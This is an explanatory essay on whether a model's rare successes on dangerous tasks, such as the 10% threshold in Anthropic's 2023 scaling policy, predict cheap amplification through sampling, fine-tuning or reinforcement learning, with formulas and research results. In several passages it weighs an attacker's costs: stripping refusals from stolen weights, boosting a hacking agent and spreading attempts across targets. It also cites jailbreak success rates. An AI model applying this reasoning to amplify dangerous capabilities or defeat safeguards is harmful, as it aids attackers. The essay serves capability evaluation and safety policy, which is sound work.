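# Whether Low Success Rates on Dangerous Tasks Predict Cheap Amplification Through Further Training

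## The claim that a one-in-ten success is close to reliable success

AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or spreading copies of themselves across a network, and a model often succeeds at such a task in only some of its attempts. A rare success might be a fluke or an early sign of a skill that a little more work would make dependable. In September 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. In the policy's test of autonomous abilities, a model got ten tries at each task and passed the task if it succeeded once (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate on a task "can likely be easily improved" until it succeeds far more often. The company presented this as an expectation and cited no experiment.

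The test had five placeholder tasks, each about two to eight hours' work for a human expert. A model met the evaluation threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, each in at least 10% of attempts. At that point, Anthropic had to have stronger security in place or pause training. With ten attempts at each task, three successes in fifty attempts could be enough, one on each of three tasks. Anthropic applied the same boundary to its Claude 3 models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) objected in *Responsible Scaling*, its comparison of company policies with government guidance, that such a boundary is hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

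The same policy also set a cost standard, under which Anthropic would treat a model as dangerous if it could do serious harm either immediately or after post-training that cost "less than 1% of the total training cost". Post-training here meant any improvement after the main training run, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), better prompts, new tools, and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps). Anthropic was concerned that someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, could fine-tune it, and thought that trained-in refusals could almost certainly be removed within the 1%. It replaced the figure with more general requirements in October 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

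### Attempts, verifiers and training

The success rate, written p or pass@1, is the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single task with independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 10%, ten attempts produce at least one success about 65% of the time, so a ten-attempt test misses a true 10% rate about one time in three. Evaluators do not know the true rate, so they have to estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from a finite record. Putting the observed rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex. The paper instead computes the share of all possible sets of k recorded attempts that contain at least one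 success. If one of twelve recorded attempts succeeded, this method estimates pass@10 at 10/12, or 83%, while the simple formula gives 58%.

All of this assumes a verifier, which decides whether an attempt has succeeded. It may be an answer key, a test suite for a program or, in capture-the-flag hacking contests, a check that the contestant has found a hidden string. A verifier also makes best-of-n possible, in which the model makes n attempts and the user keeps the one that the verifier or a scoring model rates highest. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that choosing among 100 candidate solutions improved performance on one mathematics benchmark more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, though each answer cost about 200 times as much to produce.

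Two kinds of training use the same ingredients to change the model itself. In one, self-training on successes, a developer samples many attempts, discards the failures and fine-tunes the model on the rest, often in repeated rounds. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists this method among five ways an attacker could improve a hacking agent without any outside source of knowledge.

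Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards also learns from failures. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026, a survey of verifier errors). One success in a group of ten gives an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the success scores +3 and each failure about −0.33. The training step then makes the successful behaviour more likely and the rest less likely. If all ten attempts fail or all ten succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A group of ten contains at least one success 65% of the time when the success rate is 10%, but only 1% of the time when it is one in a thousand.

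Training of this kind reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, right or wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes a case in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. If the verifier for a dangerous task had a loophole, a rising score would not show that the model was getting better at the task.

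### Three different claims

Someone who says that a model with a one-in-ten success rate is close to reliable may mean that more sampling will produce a success, that training can make the model reliable on the same tasks, or that training can make it reliable on new tasks of the same kind. These claims need different evidence and matter to different attackers.

If a model's success rate is above zero and a verifier can recognise a successful attempt, repeated sampling will eventually find one. For a 90% chance of at least one success, a model needs about 22 attempts at a success rate of 10%, 230 at 1% and 2,300 at 0.1%. Anthropic's 2023 protocol allowed up to roughly $1,000 of computing per attempt, and at that price the attempts would cost $22,000, $230,000 and $2.3 million. The attacker must also be able to fail without consequence. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that reset,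 such as a program running on the attacker's own machine, from environments that retain the effects of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords. Against the login page, the attacker depends almost entirely on the chance of success on the first try, which sampling does not raise.

Training on the same tasks can raise a model's one-in-ten chance of success, though perhaps by teaching it one particular solution. This improvement is less useful than it sounds, because a person who already has one verified success may have the password or working program they wanted and no reason to produce it again.

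An attacker needs reliability on new tasks to succeed against a system that nobody has used for practice. Wei and colleagues draw a related distinction between compute used during an attack, which mostly improves results on the task at hand, and compute used beforehand, which tends to build skill that transfers to other tasks. Anthropic's protocol also leaned toward new tasks, since it called for training the model on tasks similar but not identical to the test tasks. However, the sentence about improving on 10% does not specify whether the improvement is on the same task or on others like it.

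A skill can spread well beyond the successes that reinforced it, at least in a small, controlled setting. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. Each puzzle paired an obstacle with a familiar tool, such as a chest with its key. Sometimes the tool failed by chance, and sometimes it had stopped working permanently and the model had to switch to another. The researchers made early switching rare in the training data and then ran RL 210 times. The model learned to switch on none of the nine tested rules in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some of them in 19. In one run the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one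 fails. But all the puzzles shared one structure by design, and it would be surprising if two real pieces of vulnerable software had as much in common.

### Average rates and per-task rates

Published success rates are usually averages over a set of tasks, and an average can hide very different situations. Suppose a model scores 2% on a benchmark of fifty tasks. It may have a 2% chance on every task, or it may solve one task every time and the other forty-nine never. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) treats a benchmark's pass@k as the average of a separate curve for each problem, and the two models' curves part quickly:

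| Attempts per task | 2% on every task | One task always, 49 never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% |

The two models would also respond differently to training. If attempts are sampled in groups of ten, 18% of the first model's groups contain a success. The second model always succeeds on one task and always fails on the other forty-nine, so none of its groups provides a learning signal for GRPO.

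The rule of thumb is often stated in a way that blurs the difference between a model's success rate on one problem and the share of problems it solves. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, RL can potentially take a model that solves 10% of mathematics problems to 80%, while a model that solves 0% will make no progress. The guide explains this in terms of a single prompt, where a model that never answers correctly has no success to reinforce. But the 10% is a share of problems. If a model always solved a tenth of the problems and had no chance on the rest, it would make no progress either.

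Anthropic's rule counts each task separately. A model that always solved two of the five tasks and never solved the other three would stay below the threshold, with an average success rate of 40%. A model that solved three tasks one time in ten and never solved the other two would meet it, with an average of 6%. Ranking the second model above the first makes sense only if 10% success rates are easy to raise.

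### What "cheap" is measured against

The 1% standard measures cost as a share of the original training cost, and by that measure many improvements are cheap. Davidson and colleagues reviewed a range of post-training techniques and found that the fine-tuning typically took under 1% of the original training compute and sometimes under 0.01%. They put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. But the same percentage is a larger sum when the original training costs more. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, Poleg shows in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training runs now cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, so 1% of such a run is millions of dollars. A criminal group might be unable to afford that, even though it counts as small under the policy's standard.

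GPU hours and dollars are a better guide to who can afford the work. Wei and colleagues gave their imagined attacker eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. In that time, they raised an agent's score on a set of capture-the-flag tasks for high school students by more than 40% relative to its starting point. At $2 per H100 hour, the price used in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released language model, eight hours cost $16.

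The Olmo 3 report also shows how much more general post-training can cost. Computing for the model cost $2.75 million in total. For one stage of fine-tuning, its developers tried four learning rates (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model), using 256 GPUs for 36 hours on each. That took about 37,000 GPU hours and cost about $74,000, nearly 3% of the total, before any RL.

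Expert labour is harder to price, and Davidson and colleagues left it out of their estimates. Olmo 3's developers ran post-training stages several times because RL theory is not developed enough to predict the right settings. Someone also has to collect practice tasks and build a verifier. A capture-the-flag challenge has a built-in check, but checking a laboratory procedure may mean carrying it out, in which case computing could be the smallest part of the cost.

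### Why a success rate may be low

How close a 10% success rate is to reliable success depends on why the other 90% of attempts fail. If the model refuses nine times in ten and succeeds whenever it tries, it already has the skill, and removing the refusals is enough. Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy that refusals could produce false negatives in this way. Formatting errors are similar, because the model finds the answer but submits it in a form that the verifier rejects. RL is not the right tool for fixing these errors. For a format or a fixed procedure, *What Broke & Why* recommends imitation, meaning fine-tuning on examples of the desired output, as faster, cheaper and more stable.

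Fixing poor tool use takes more training, but sometimes not much more. Davidson and colleagues estimated that teaching Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools took about 0.1% of the compute used in its original training. Toolformer then outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time.

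Anthropic's expectation probably fits best when a model knows the steps of a task but executes them unreliably. If a task has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task in 12% of attempts. If its accuracy on each step rises to 99%, it completes the task in 82% of attempts. The model can improve this much by making fewer mistakes, without any new ideas, and every complete success is an example of all twenty steps done correctly.

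Training on occasional successes helps less when a model lacks necessary knowledge. The model may still hit on a missing fact one time in ten, and training on that success can teach it the fact for that task, but not the different fact that the next task requires. Fine-tuning on outside documents might supply it, but part of the danger would then come from the documents, which is why Wei and colleagues kept external information out of their experiments.

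The extreme case is a lucky guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing has a 25% success rate, well above Anthropic's bar, and repeated training on the question would teach it only the letter of the answer. The success rate alone cannot distinguish luck from a skill that sometimes fails. Under Anthropic's 2023 protocol, a person read the transcripts and summarised why the model had failed, to catch cases such as giving up early or getting stuck in a loop. Someone would also need to read the successful transcripts to spot lucky guesses.

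## What theory says about learning from rare successes

An attempt has to succeed before training can reinforce it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, because all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Let W be the average number of attempts needed to get the first success. The model always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p that attempt fails and the wait starts over, so W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. The average wait is therefore 10 attempts at a success rate of 10% and 1,000 at 0.1%. But when p is small, a run of 1/p attempts still has about a 37% chance of containing no success.

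### How far the model has to move

The wait for a success grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the success rate, but the change a model needs to become reliable grows much more slowly. The usual measure of that change is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability/old probability) over outputs from the new model. If the new model behaves exactly like the original except that it never fails, each successful output is 1/p times as likely as before, so the divergence is log(1/p). In natural logarithms, that is 2.3 at a success rate of 10%, 4.6 at 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%, so the divergence only triples when the success rate falls a hundredfold.

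Best-of-n covers part of this distance without any training. Suppose a scoring model ranks all possible outputs without ties, and write each output's rank as a number u between 0 and 1, so that a random attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. The best of n attempts then has probability density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), and log u averages −1/n for the best of n attempts, so the divergence comes to

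log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 for ten attempts and 3.6 for a hundred. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It overstates the shift when a model is likely to produce the same output more than once. In the paper's example, where a model has two equally likely outputs and one is better, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. A pass/fail verifier also keeps the divergence below the formula's value. At a success rate of 10%, best-of-10 succeeds 65% of the time and moves the distribution by about 0.89, and no number of attempts can move it by more than 2.3.

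Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to RL so that the model keeps its other abilities. With a penalty of strength β and a reward of 1 for success, the best possible model's odds of success are the original model's odds multiplied by e^(1/β). At β = 0.2 the multiplier is 148, which raises a 10% success rate to 94% but a 0.1% success rate only to 13%. Mroueh (2025) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that under GRPO with such a penalty, the success rate settles above where it began, at a level that depends on the starting rate and the penalty, so the trained model may still be unreliable. Someone training a stolen model could remove the penalty.

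### What a group of attempts teaches

The chance that a group of N attempts has the mix of success and failure that GRPO needs is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) showed in *F-GRPO*. At low success rates the middle term hardly matters, and the formula reduces to the chance of at least one success. With groups of 16, the figures are:

| Success rate | Chance that a group contains a success | Attempts made per group with a success |
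|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,008 |

Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but they also require more attempts, so at a 0.1% success rate the developer still makes about 1,000 attempts for each success.

A single success also gives a noisy training signal. If k of the G attempts in a group succeed, GRPO gives each success a score of √((G − k)/k) and each failure −√(k/(G − k)). One success in a group of 16 therefore scores +3.87, and the fifteen failures score −0.26 each. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) proves that the signal-to-noise ratio improves as successes become more common. When only one attempt succeeds, the update reinforces that attempt alone, including any pointless detours or lucky guesses along with the useful steps.

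Training can also make a rare method less likely while raising the overall success rate. Suppose a model solves a task by a common method in 9% of attempts and by an unusual one in 1%. Plyusov and colleagues' formula implies that 67% of groups of 16 attempts contain the common method but not the unusual one. Training on those groups makes the common method more likely and can make the unusual one less likely. In the researchers' simulation of a model with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct output rose at every group size, but at intermediate group sizes it became concentrated in a smaller set of correct outputs. An attacker who needs one working method would lose little on the practice task, but might miss the unusual method on a target where the common one fails.

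### How fast a low success rate climbs

A model with only two actions, one that always succeeds and one that always fails, can be solved exactly. Let p be the probability of success and θ the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and let training adjust θ directly. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Policy gradient methods, the family of RL algorithms that includes GRPO, move θ in the direction that raises the average reward. In the plain version, θ moves at a speed equal to the slope of the average reward, which is p(1 − p), so p rises at speed p²(1 − p)². When p is small, this speed is roughly p², so the time p takes to rise from near zero is about 1/p₀, where p₀ is its starting value.

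GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds this up. The standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is √(p(1 − p)), so θ now rises at speed √(p(1 − p)) and p at roughly p^(3/2). The escape time falls to about 2/√p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that this amounts to climbing a different function of the success rate. Plain policy gradient climbs p itself, GRPO climbs 2·arcsin √p in the idealised case, and self-training on successes climbs something close to log p. Climbing log p makes θ rise at speed 1 − p, and the escape time grows only like log(1/p). The exact times to reach a 50% success rate, counted as training steps multiplied by the learning rate, are:

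| Starting success rate | Plain policy gradient | Divided by the standard deviation | Climbing log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | 7.9 |

These times assume exact gradients, as if each step averaged over an unlimited number of attempts. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which proves the same arcsine result, notes that real groups are finite. The difference is large at low success rates. At a success rate of 0.1%, GRPO's division would strengthen the push about 32-fold with exact gradients. But Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups implies that a group of M attempts can strengthen it by a factor of at most √(M − 1), which is 3.87 for 16 attempts. The time to go from 0.1% to 50% is then at least 260 rather than 63, and at very low success rates it is again proportional to 1/p.

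Climbing log p runs into the same difficulty. *RL2ML* (2026) uses the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)^k is 1 minus pass@k, so raising log p means raising pass@1, plus half of pass@2, plus a third of pass@3, and so on. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary RL keeps only the first term. A method that uses N attempts per problem can keep only the first N terms. At a success rate of 0.1%, using 16 attempts makes the gradient about 16 times as large as in ordinary RL, while the full sum would make it 1,000 times as large. A developer can get the full sum by sampling until a success appears, but early in training each success takes about 1,000 attempts. The total number of attempts needed to raise the success rate is still of order 1/p.

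*Learning on the Job* (2025) calculates that the average size of GRPO's scores is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on a problem. This average peaks at 1 when p is 50%, and falls to 0.6 at 10% and 0.06 at 0.1%. A developer facing a task with a 0.1% success rate might therefore do better to start with easier tasks that use the same skill, if any exist.

A third action can slow learning further. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) reports a simulation with rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, in which the model began with a strong preference for the second-best action. As the gap Δ shrank from 0.5 to 0.01, the time plain policy gradient took to escape this preference grew faster than 1/Δ. The escape is slowest when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best, which makes the delay less of a concern for a developer. Still, the 1/p result depends on there being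 only one way to earn reward.

### Long tasks

Small gains per step compound even more strongly when the starting success rate is very low. On a ten-step task where every step must be right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes about 0.1% of attempts. At 90% per step, it completes 35%, so less than doubling the accuracy of each step raises the success rate more than 350-fold. The model would need about 93% accuracy per step to complete half of its attempts.

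The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which may not be true of real tasks. Suppose the model always gets nine steps right and gets the tenth right one time in a thousand. The success rate is still 0.1%, but practice on the other nine steps would not raise it. Errors may also be correlated. If one early misunderstanding spoils every later step, and the model avoids it half the time, then it gets each step right half the time and completes the whole task half the time. If the steps were independent, the same 50% accuracy per step would give a success rate of about 0.1%.

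Recovery from mistakes also changes the figures. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analysed a case in which an attempt can still succeed after a wrong step. If each wrong step leaves a 50% chance of success and the model gets each of ten steps right half the time, its success rate is 0.75^10, or 5.6%. An evaluator who assumed that every mistake was fatal would infer from this rate that the model gets each step right 75% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

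When training uses only the final result, nothing directly indicates which steps deserve credit. Barzilai and colleagues modelled a language model as choosing one of several ready-made skills at each step, with training able to change only the choices. In this setup, training on successes reinforces a skill at a given step if picking it gives a higher chance of eventual success than picking something else, and suppresses it if the chance is lower. When the correct choice has a clear advantage at every step throughout training, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

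That result is less optimistic than it sounds because it counts updates, not attempts, and the model could resample until it had a success for each update. If a task has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of a fatal mistake, the first success takes about 1,000 attempts on average. With thirty such steps, it takes about a billion. Long tasks are learnable in this setting once the model has successes to learn from, but a model that cannot recover from mistakes may never produce any.

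Some problems offer no credit for partial progress. In a parity problem, the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A procedure that uses the wrong subset still gets the answer right half the time, so getting one more bit right gives the learner almost no signal until all the others are right. The advantage of a correct choice shrinks exponentially with the number of bits, to about one in half a million for twenty bits. Barzilai and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in ordinary reasoning tasks, where a wrong step usually lowers the chance of success. A password lock may be an exception, since a guess with nine of ten characters correct still fails.

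In their last example, a model with a higher initial success rate improves less with training. The model makes two choices in a row. Two correct choices always pass the verifier, two wrong choices pass on half of the prompts, and a mixture always fails. If the model initially makes each choice correctly less than a third of the time, training drives it to the wrong choice and a success rate of 50%, where it stays. If it starts above a third, training takes it to 100%. A model that starts with a 20% chance of making each choice correctly therefore goes from a success rate of 36% to 50%, while one that starts with a 40% chance goes from 34% to 100%.

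### From one success to new tasks

Making a model repeat one verified success is easy. The developer has the complete output and can fine-tune the model to produce it more often, with no further search. The log p column of the table above covers this case for the two-action model. Starting from 0.1% takes only about two and a half times as long as starting from 10%. A large network also has enough parameters to memorise a single answer without learning why it works.

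In a small extension of the two-action model, transfer depends on how similar the tasks are. Each task has a feature vector of length 1, and the log-odds of success are a weighted sum of those features. Training on task A adds a multiple of A's features to the weights, which raises the log-odds on task B in proportion to the similarity of the two tasks. Similarity is 1 if their features are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Raising A's success rate from 0.1% to 50% adds 6.9 to its log-odds. If B also starts at 0.1% and has a similarity of 0.1 to A, its log-odds rise by 0.69 and its success rate rises to 0.2%. With a similarity of 0.5, its success rate reaches about 3%.

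Gains on B from practicing several tasks add together. Ten practice tasks that are unrelated to each other, each with a similarity of 0.1 to B, would together raise B to 50%. The breadth of the practice set can therefore matter more than perfect performance on any one task. A success rate on A contains no information about A's similarity to B, so the 10% rule cannot by itself determine whether training on A will transfer to B. Real networks also change their features during training, which could make transfer better or worse than this sum predicts.

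### Coverage and sharpening

Theorists use "coverage" to mean how much probability the starting model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by dividing each answer's probability under the ideal trained model by its probability under the starting model and taking the largest ratio, so a high number means poor coverage. For a model that must go from success rate p to near certainty, the ratio is about 1/p. They prove that in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must draw about as many samples as this ratio, up to a ceiling that depends on the KL penalty, unless it tests a large share of all possible answers.

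The number of checks need not grow in the same way, because an algorithm can generate many answers and have the verifier check only the most informative ones. This could matter for laboratory work, where a check may cost far more than an attempt. However, the number of checks that Foster and colleagues guarantee will be enough for their own algorithm grows with the square of the number of features in the model's final layer. Modern language models have thousands of these features, so the guaranteed number is in the millions, far more than the roughly 1,000 checks that plain sampling needs at a success rate of 0.1%.

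The lower bound assumes that the learner can find out about good answers only by sampling the model, and that training adjusts only a final linear layer. The first assumption is easy to violate in practice. A person who can write or find a correct solution can fine-tune the model on it instead of sampling the model until it produces one. Davis and Recht make the same exception when they note that training on correct answers makes no progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce any.

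Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, studied what a model can gain without an outside verifier. Their term "sharpening" means training a model to concentrate on the answers it already rates highest. In the version they analysed, the rating is the probability the model gives the whole answer. The model samples several answers, keeps the most probable and trains on it. The number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is here the probability of the single most likely answer. Hard prompts dominate this average. If p is 50% on nine prompts and 0.1% on a tenth, the average of p is 45%, but the average of 1/p is 102.

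Sharpening helps only if the most likely answer is also a good one. In tests of seven models on six tasks, Huang and colleagues found that picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat the standard method of choosing the most likely word at each step. On a dangerous task with a low success rate, the most likely answer may well be a failure, and sharpening would then make success rarer. But it could also be a success, because even the most likely long answer can have a tiny probability. The model could then improve without any verifier. Huang and colleagues also proved that deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage, but only when the set of possible models has extra structure.

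### The base model barrier

The sharpest limit comes from *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, in which Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) studied how many verdicts a learner needs. If the starting model gives the correct answer with probability α, a version of policy gradient can reach a success rate of 1 − ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

verdicts, leaving out logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The margin γ measures how clearly the model's features separate correct next words from wrong ones. For a target of 90%, the formula gives about fifty times as many verdicts when α is 0.1% as when it is 10%. The margin can matter more than the starting rate, since a tenfold smaller γ multiplies the cost by a hundred, and nobody knows its value for a real dangerous task.

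The barrier appears when the starting model is no better than random guessing. With k possible words at each position and an answer N words long, a random guess is right with probability 1/k^N. In the worst case, the number of verdicts needed then grows exponentially with N. To bring the average error on new problems below 5%, for example, the learner must improve on some of the hardest 5% of problems, so the number of verdicts needed depends on the starting model's success rate on those problems, not on its average success rate. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrated this with a small artificial model that produced answers of 128 words from a vocabulary of 32. On four of its 32 types of prompt, the starting probability of a correct answer was below one in a trillion. After about four million training attempts, the success rate on all four was still zero, as expected when the average wait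 for a success, 1/p, is more than a trillion attempts.

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is far from this barrier. Under the theorem, training works for such a model, and the amount of training required scales as 1/α. But the theorem assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct answer, that only the final layer learns, and that a single set of weights gets every prompt right. These are strong assumptions, and the last one already includes much of the transfer to new tasks that a developer would want to establish.

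Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B, an openly released language model, with its base version, making 64 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. Both models failed every attempt at the hardest problems, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of the barrier. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row, so the models may sometimes be able to solve some of those problems.

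Checking each step as the model produces it removes the barrier in their model. The learner can then find the correct words one at a time, and the number of verdicts needed grows with N × k instead of k^N. For the artificial model, that is 4,096 verdicts instead of about 10^193, and training with step-by-step checks raised the success rate on the four hopeless types of prompt. Foster and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about coverage, finding that under extra conditions the probability of each correct word matters rather than the probability of the whole answer. A hacking exercise with a separate flag for each stage would provide such partial checks, and a developer could use them to train a model that had never completed the whole exercise.

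## Repeated sampling and the measurement of rare success rates

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more problems a weak model can solve through repeated sampling. Language models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH) and programming contests (CodeContests). In a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, the model had 250 attempts to resolve each issue, all of them reported in real software projects. The scores are pass@k averaged over the problems.

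| Model and problem set | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

With enough attempts, a weaker model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. Sampling was also cheap. Five DeepSeek attempts at every issue cost $10.80 and solved 29.6% of them, while one GPT-4o attempt at each cost $39 and solved 24%. At the same price per attempt, 250 DeepSeek attempts at one issue cost $1.80.

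Gemma's success rate varied widely between problems. If the model had its average 0.02% chance on every contest problem, 10,000 attempts would solve 86% of them. It solved 7.1%, so most of its successes must have come from a small share of the problems. The Pythia models solved none, which Brown and colleagues attribute to a lack of code in the models' training data.

Some of the mathematics successes may have been guesses, since only the final answer had to match. The researchers read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and judged over 90% of them sound. Fifteen of the 105 came from problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time. Of those, eleven were sound, one was not, and three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. Rare successes can therefore reflect real skill, at least for that model. Pythia-160M is about fifty times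 smaller, and its 57% on MATH could include more lucky guesses.

### Why the average rises slowly

On a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially in k. Brown and colleagues found that average pass@k across problems improved much more slowly. For many models and problem sets, its negative logarithm followed a power law, a·k^(−b). When pass@k is close to 100%, this negative logarithm nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved.

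Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. They found the exponential decline on each individual problem they checked. They then proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the share of problems with success rates below p shrinks like p^b as p approaches zero. If b is 0.3, for example, about half as many problems have rates below 0.1% as below 1%, and about a quarter as many have rates below 0.01%. With this distribution, however many attempts the model has made, there are some problems it is only starting to solve and others that would take it far more attempts.

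Suppose, for example, that a benchmark has 150 tasks. The model's success rate is 50% on 80 of them, 5% on 40, 0.5% on 20 and 0.05% on the last 10, for an average of 28%. The table gives the expected number of unsolved tasks for this benchmark and for one on which every task has a 28% success rate.

| Attempts per task | Unsolved, mixed rates | Unsolved, 28% on every task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 |
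| 10 | 53 | 6 |
| 100 | 22 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0 |

At first, ten times as many attempts roughly halves the number of unsolved tasks, because the extra attempts solve the remaining tasks in one group but few in the harder groups. Once no harder group remains, the number falls faster. Schaeffer and colleagues found a real case of this in tests of jailbreaks, attempts to get a model past its safeguards. Llama 3 8B was jailbroken on every one of 159 harmful prompts within the attempts allowed, and the average jailbreak success rate rose faster than any power law.

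They suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers like to report clean patterns. A few dangerous tasks chosen for other reasons may not follow a power law.

The spread of rates also affects how an attacker should divide attempts among tasks. In the example, an attacker who stays with each task until it is solved needs an average of 166 attempts per task, and 80% of all attempts go to the ten hardest tasks. A single attempt at each of the 150 tasks solves 42 of them. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) proved in *More Bang for the Buck* that when nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard, the best way to allocate independent attempts is to switch tasks after every failure and come back later. An attacker who would settle for any of a thousand vulnerable systems therefore benefits from the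 average success rate, while one who wants a particular system faces the rate on that system.

### Forecasting pass@k from a few attempts

Evaluators can use the same reasoning to predict the results of attempts they cannot afford to make. They estimate how success rates are distributed across tasks and then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and takes values between 0 and 1. Under it, the average chance that all k attempts fail is a product of k fractions:

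β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

For large k this falls like k^(−α), so α is the exponent of the power law. Suppose the best fit to a short test is α = 0.3 and β = 3. The average success rate is then 9.1%, and the forecast is 37% for pass@10, 67% for pass@100 and 83% for pass@1,000. If every task had the average rate, pass@10 would be 61% and pass@100 would be over 99.9%.

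Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested this method on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem. They hid most of the attempts and predicted the hidden results from the others. Their predictions were closer to the true values than those of earlier methods. The usual earlier method fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the measured pass@k values. It sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems, partly because the measured values for different k come from the same attempts and so are not independent. Kazdan and colleagues also recommend making most attempts on the problems with the fewest successes, because the rates near zero determine pass@k at large k.

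Short tests are also worst at measuring these low success rates. In ten attempts, a task with a 0.1% success rate looks the same as an impossible one. A beta distribution gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero, so its forecast always climbs to 100% with enough attempts. The Pythia models showed no sign of such a climb in 10,000 attempts at contest problems. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its earlier failures.

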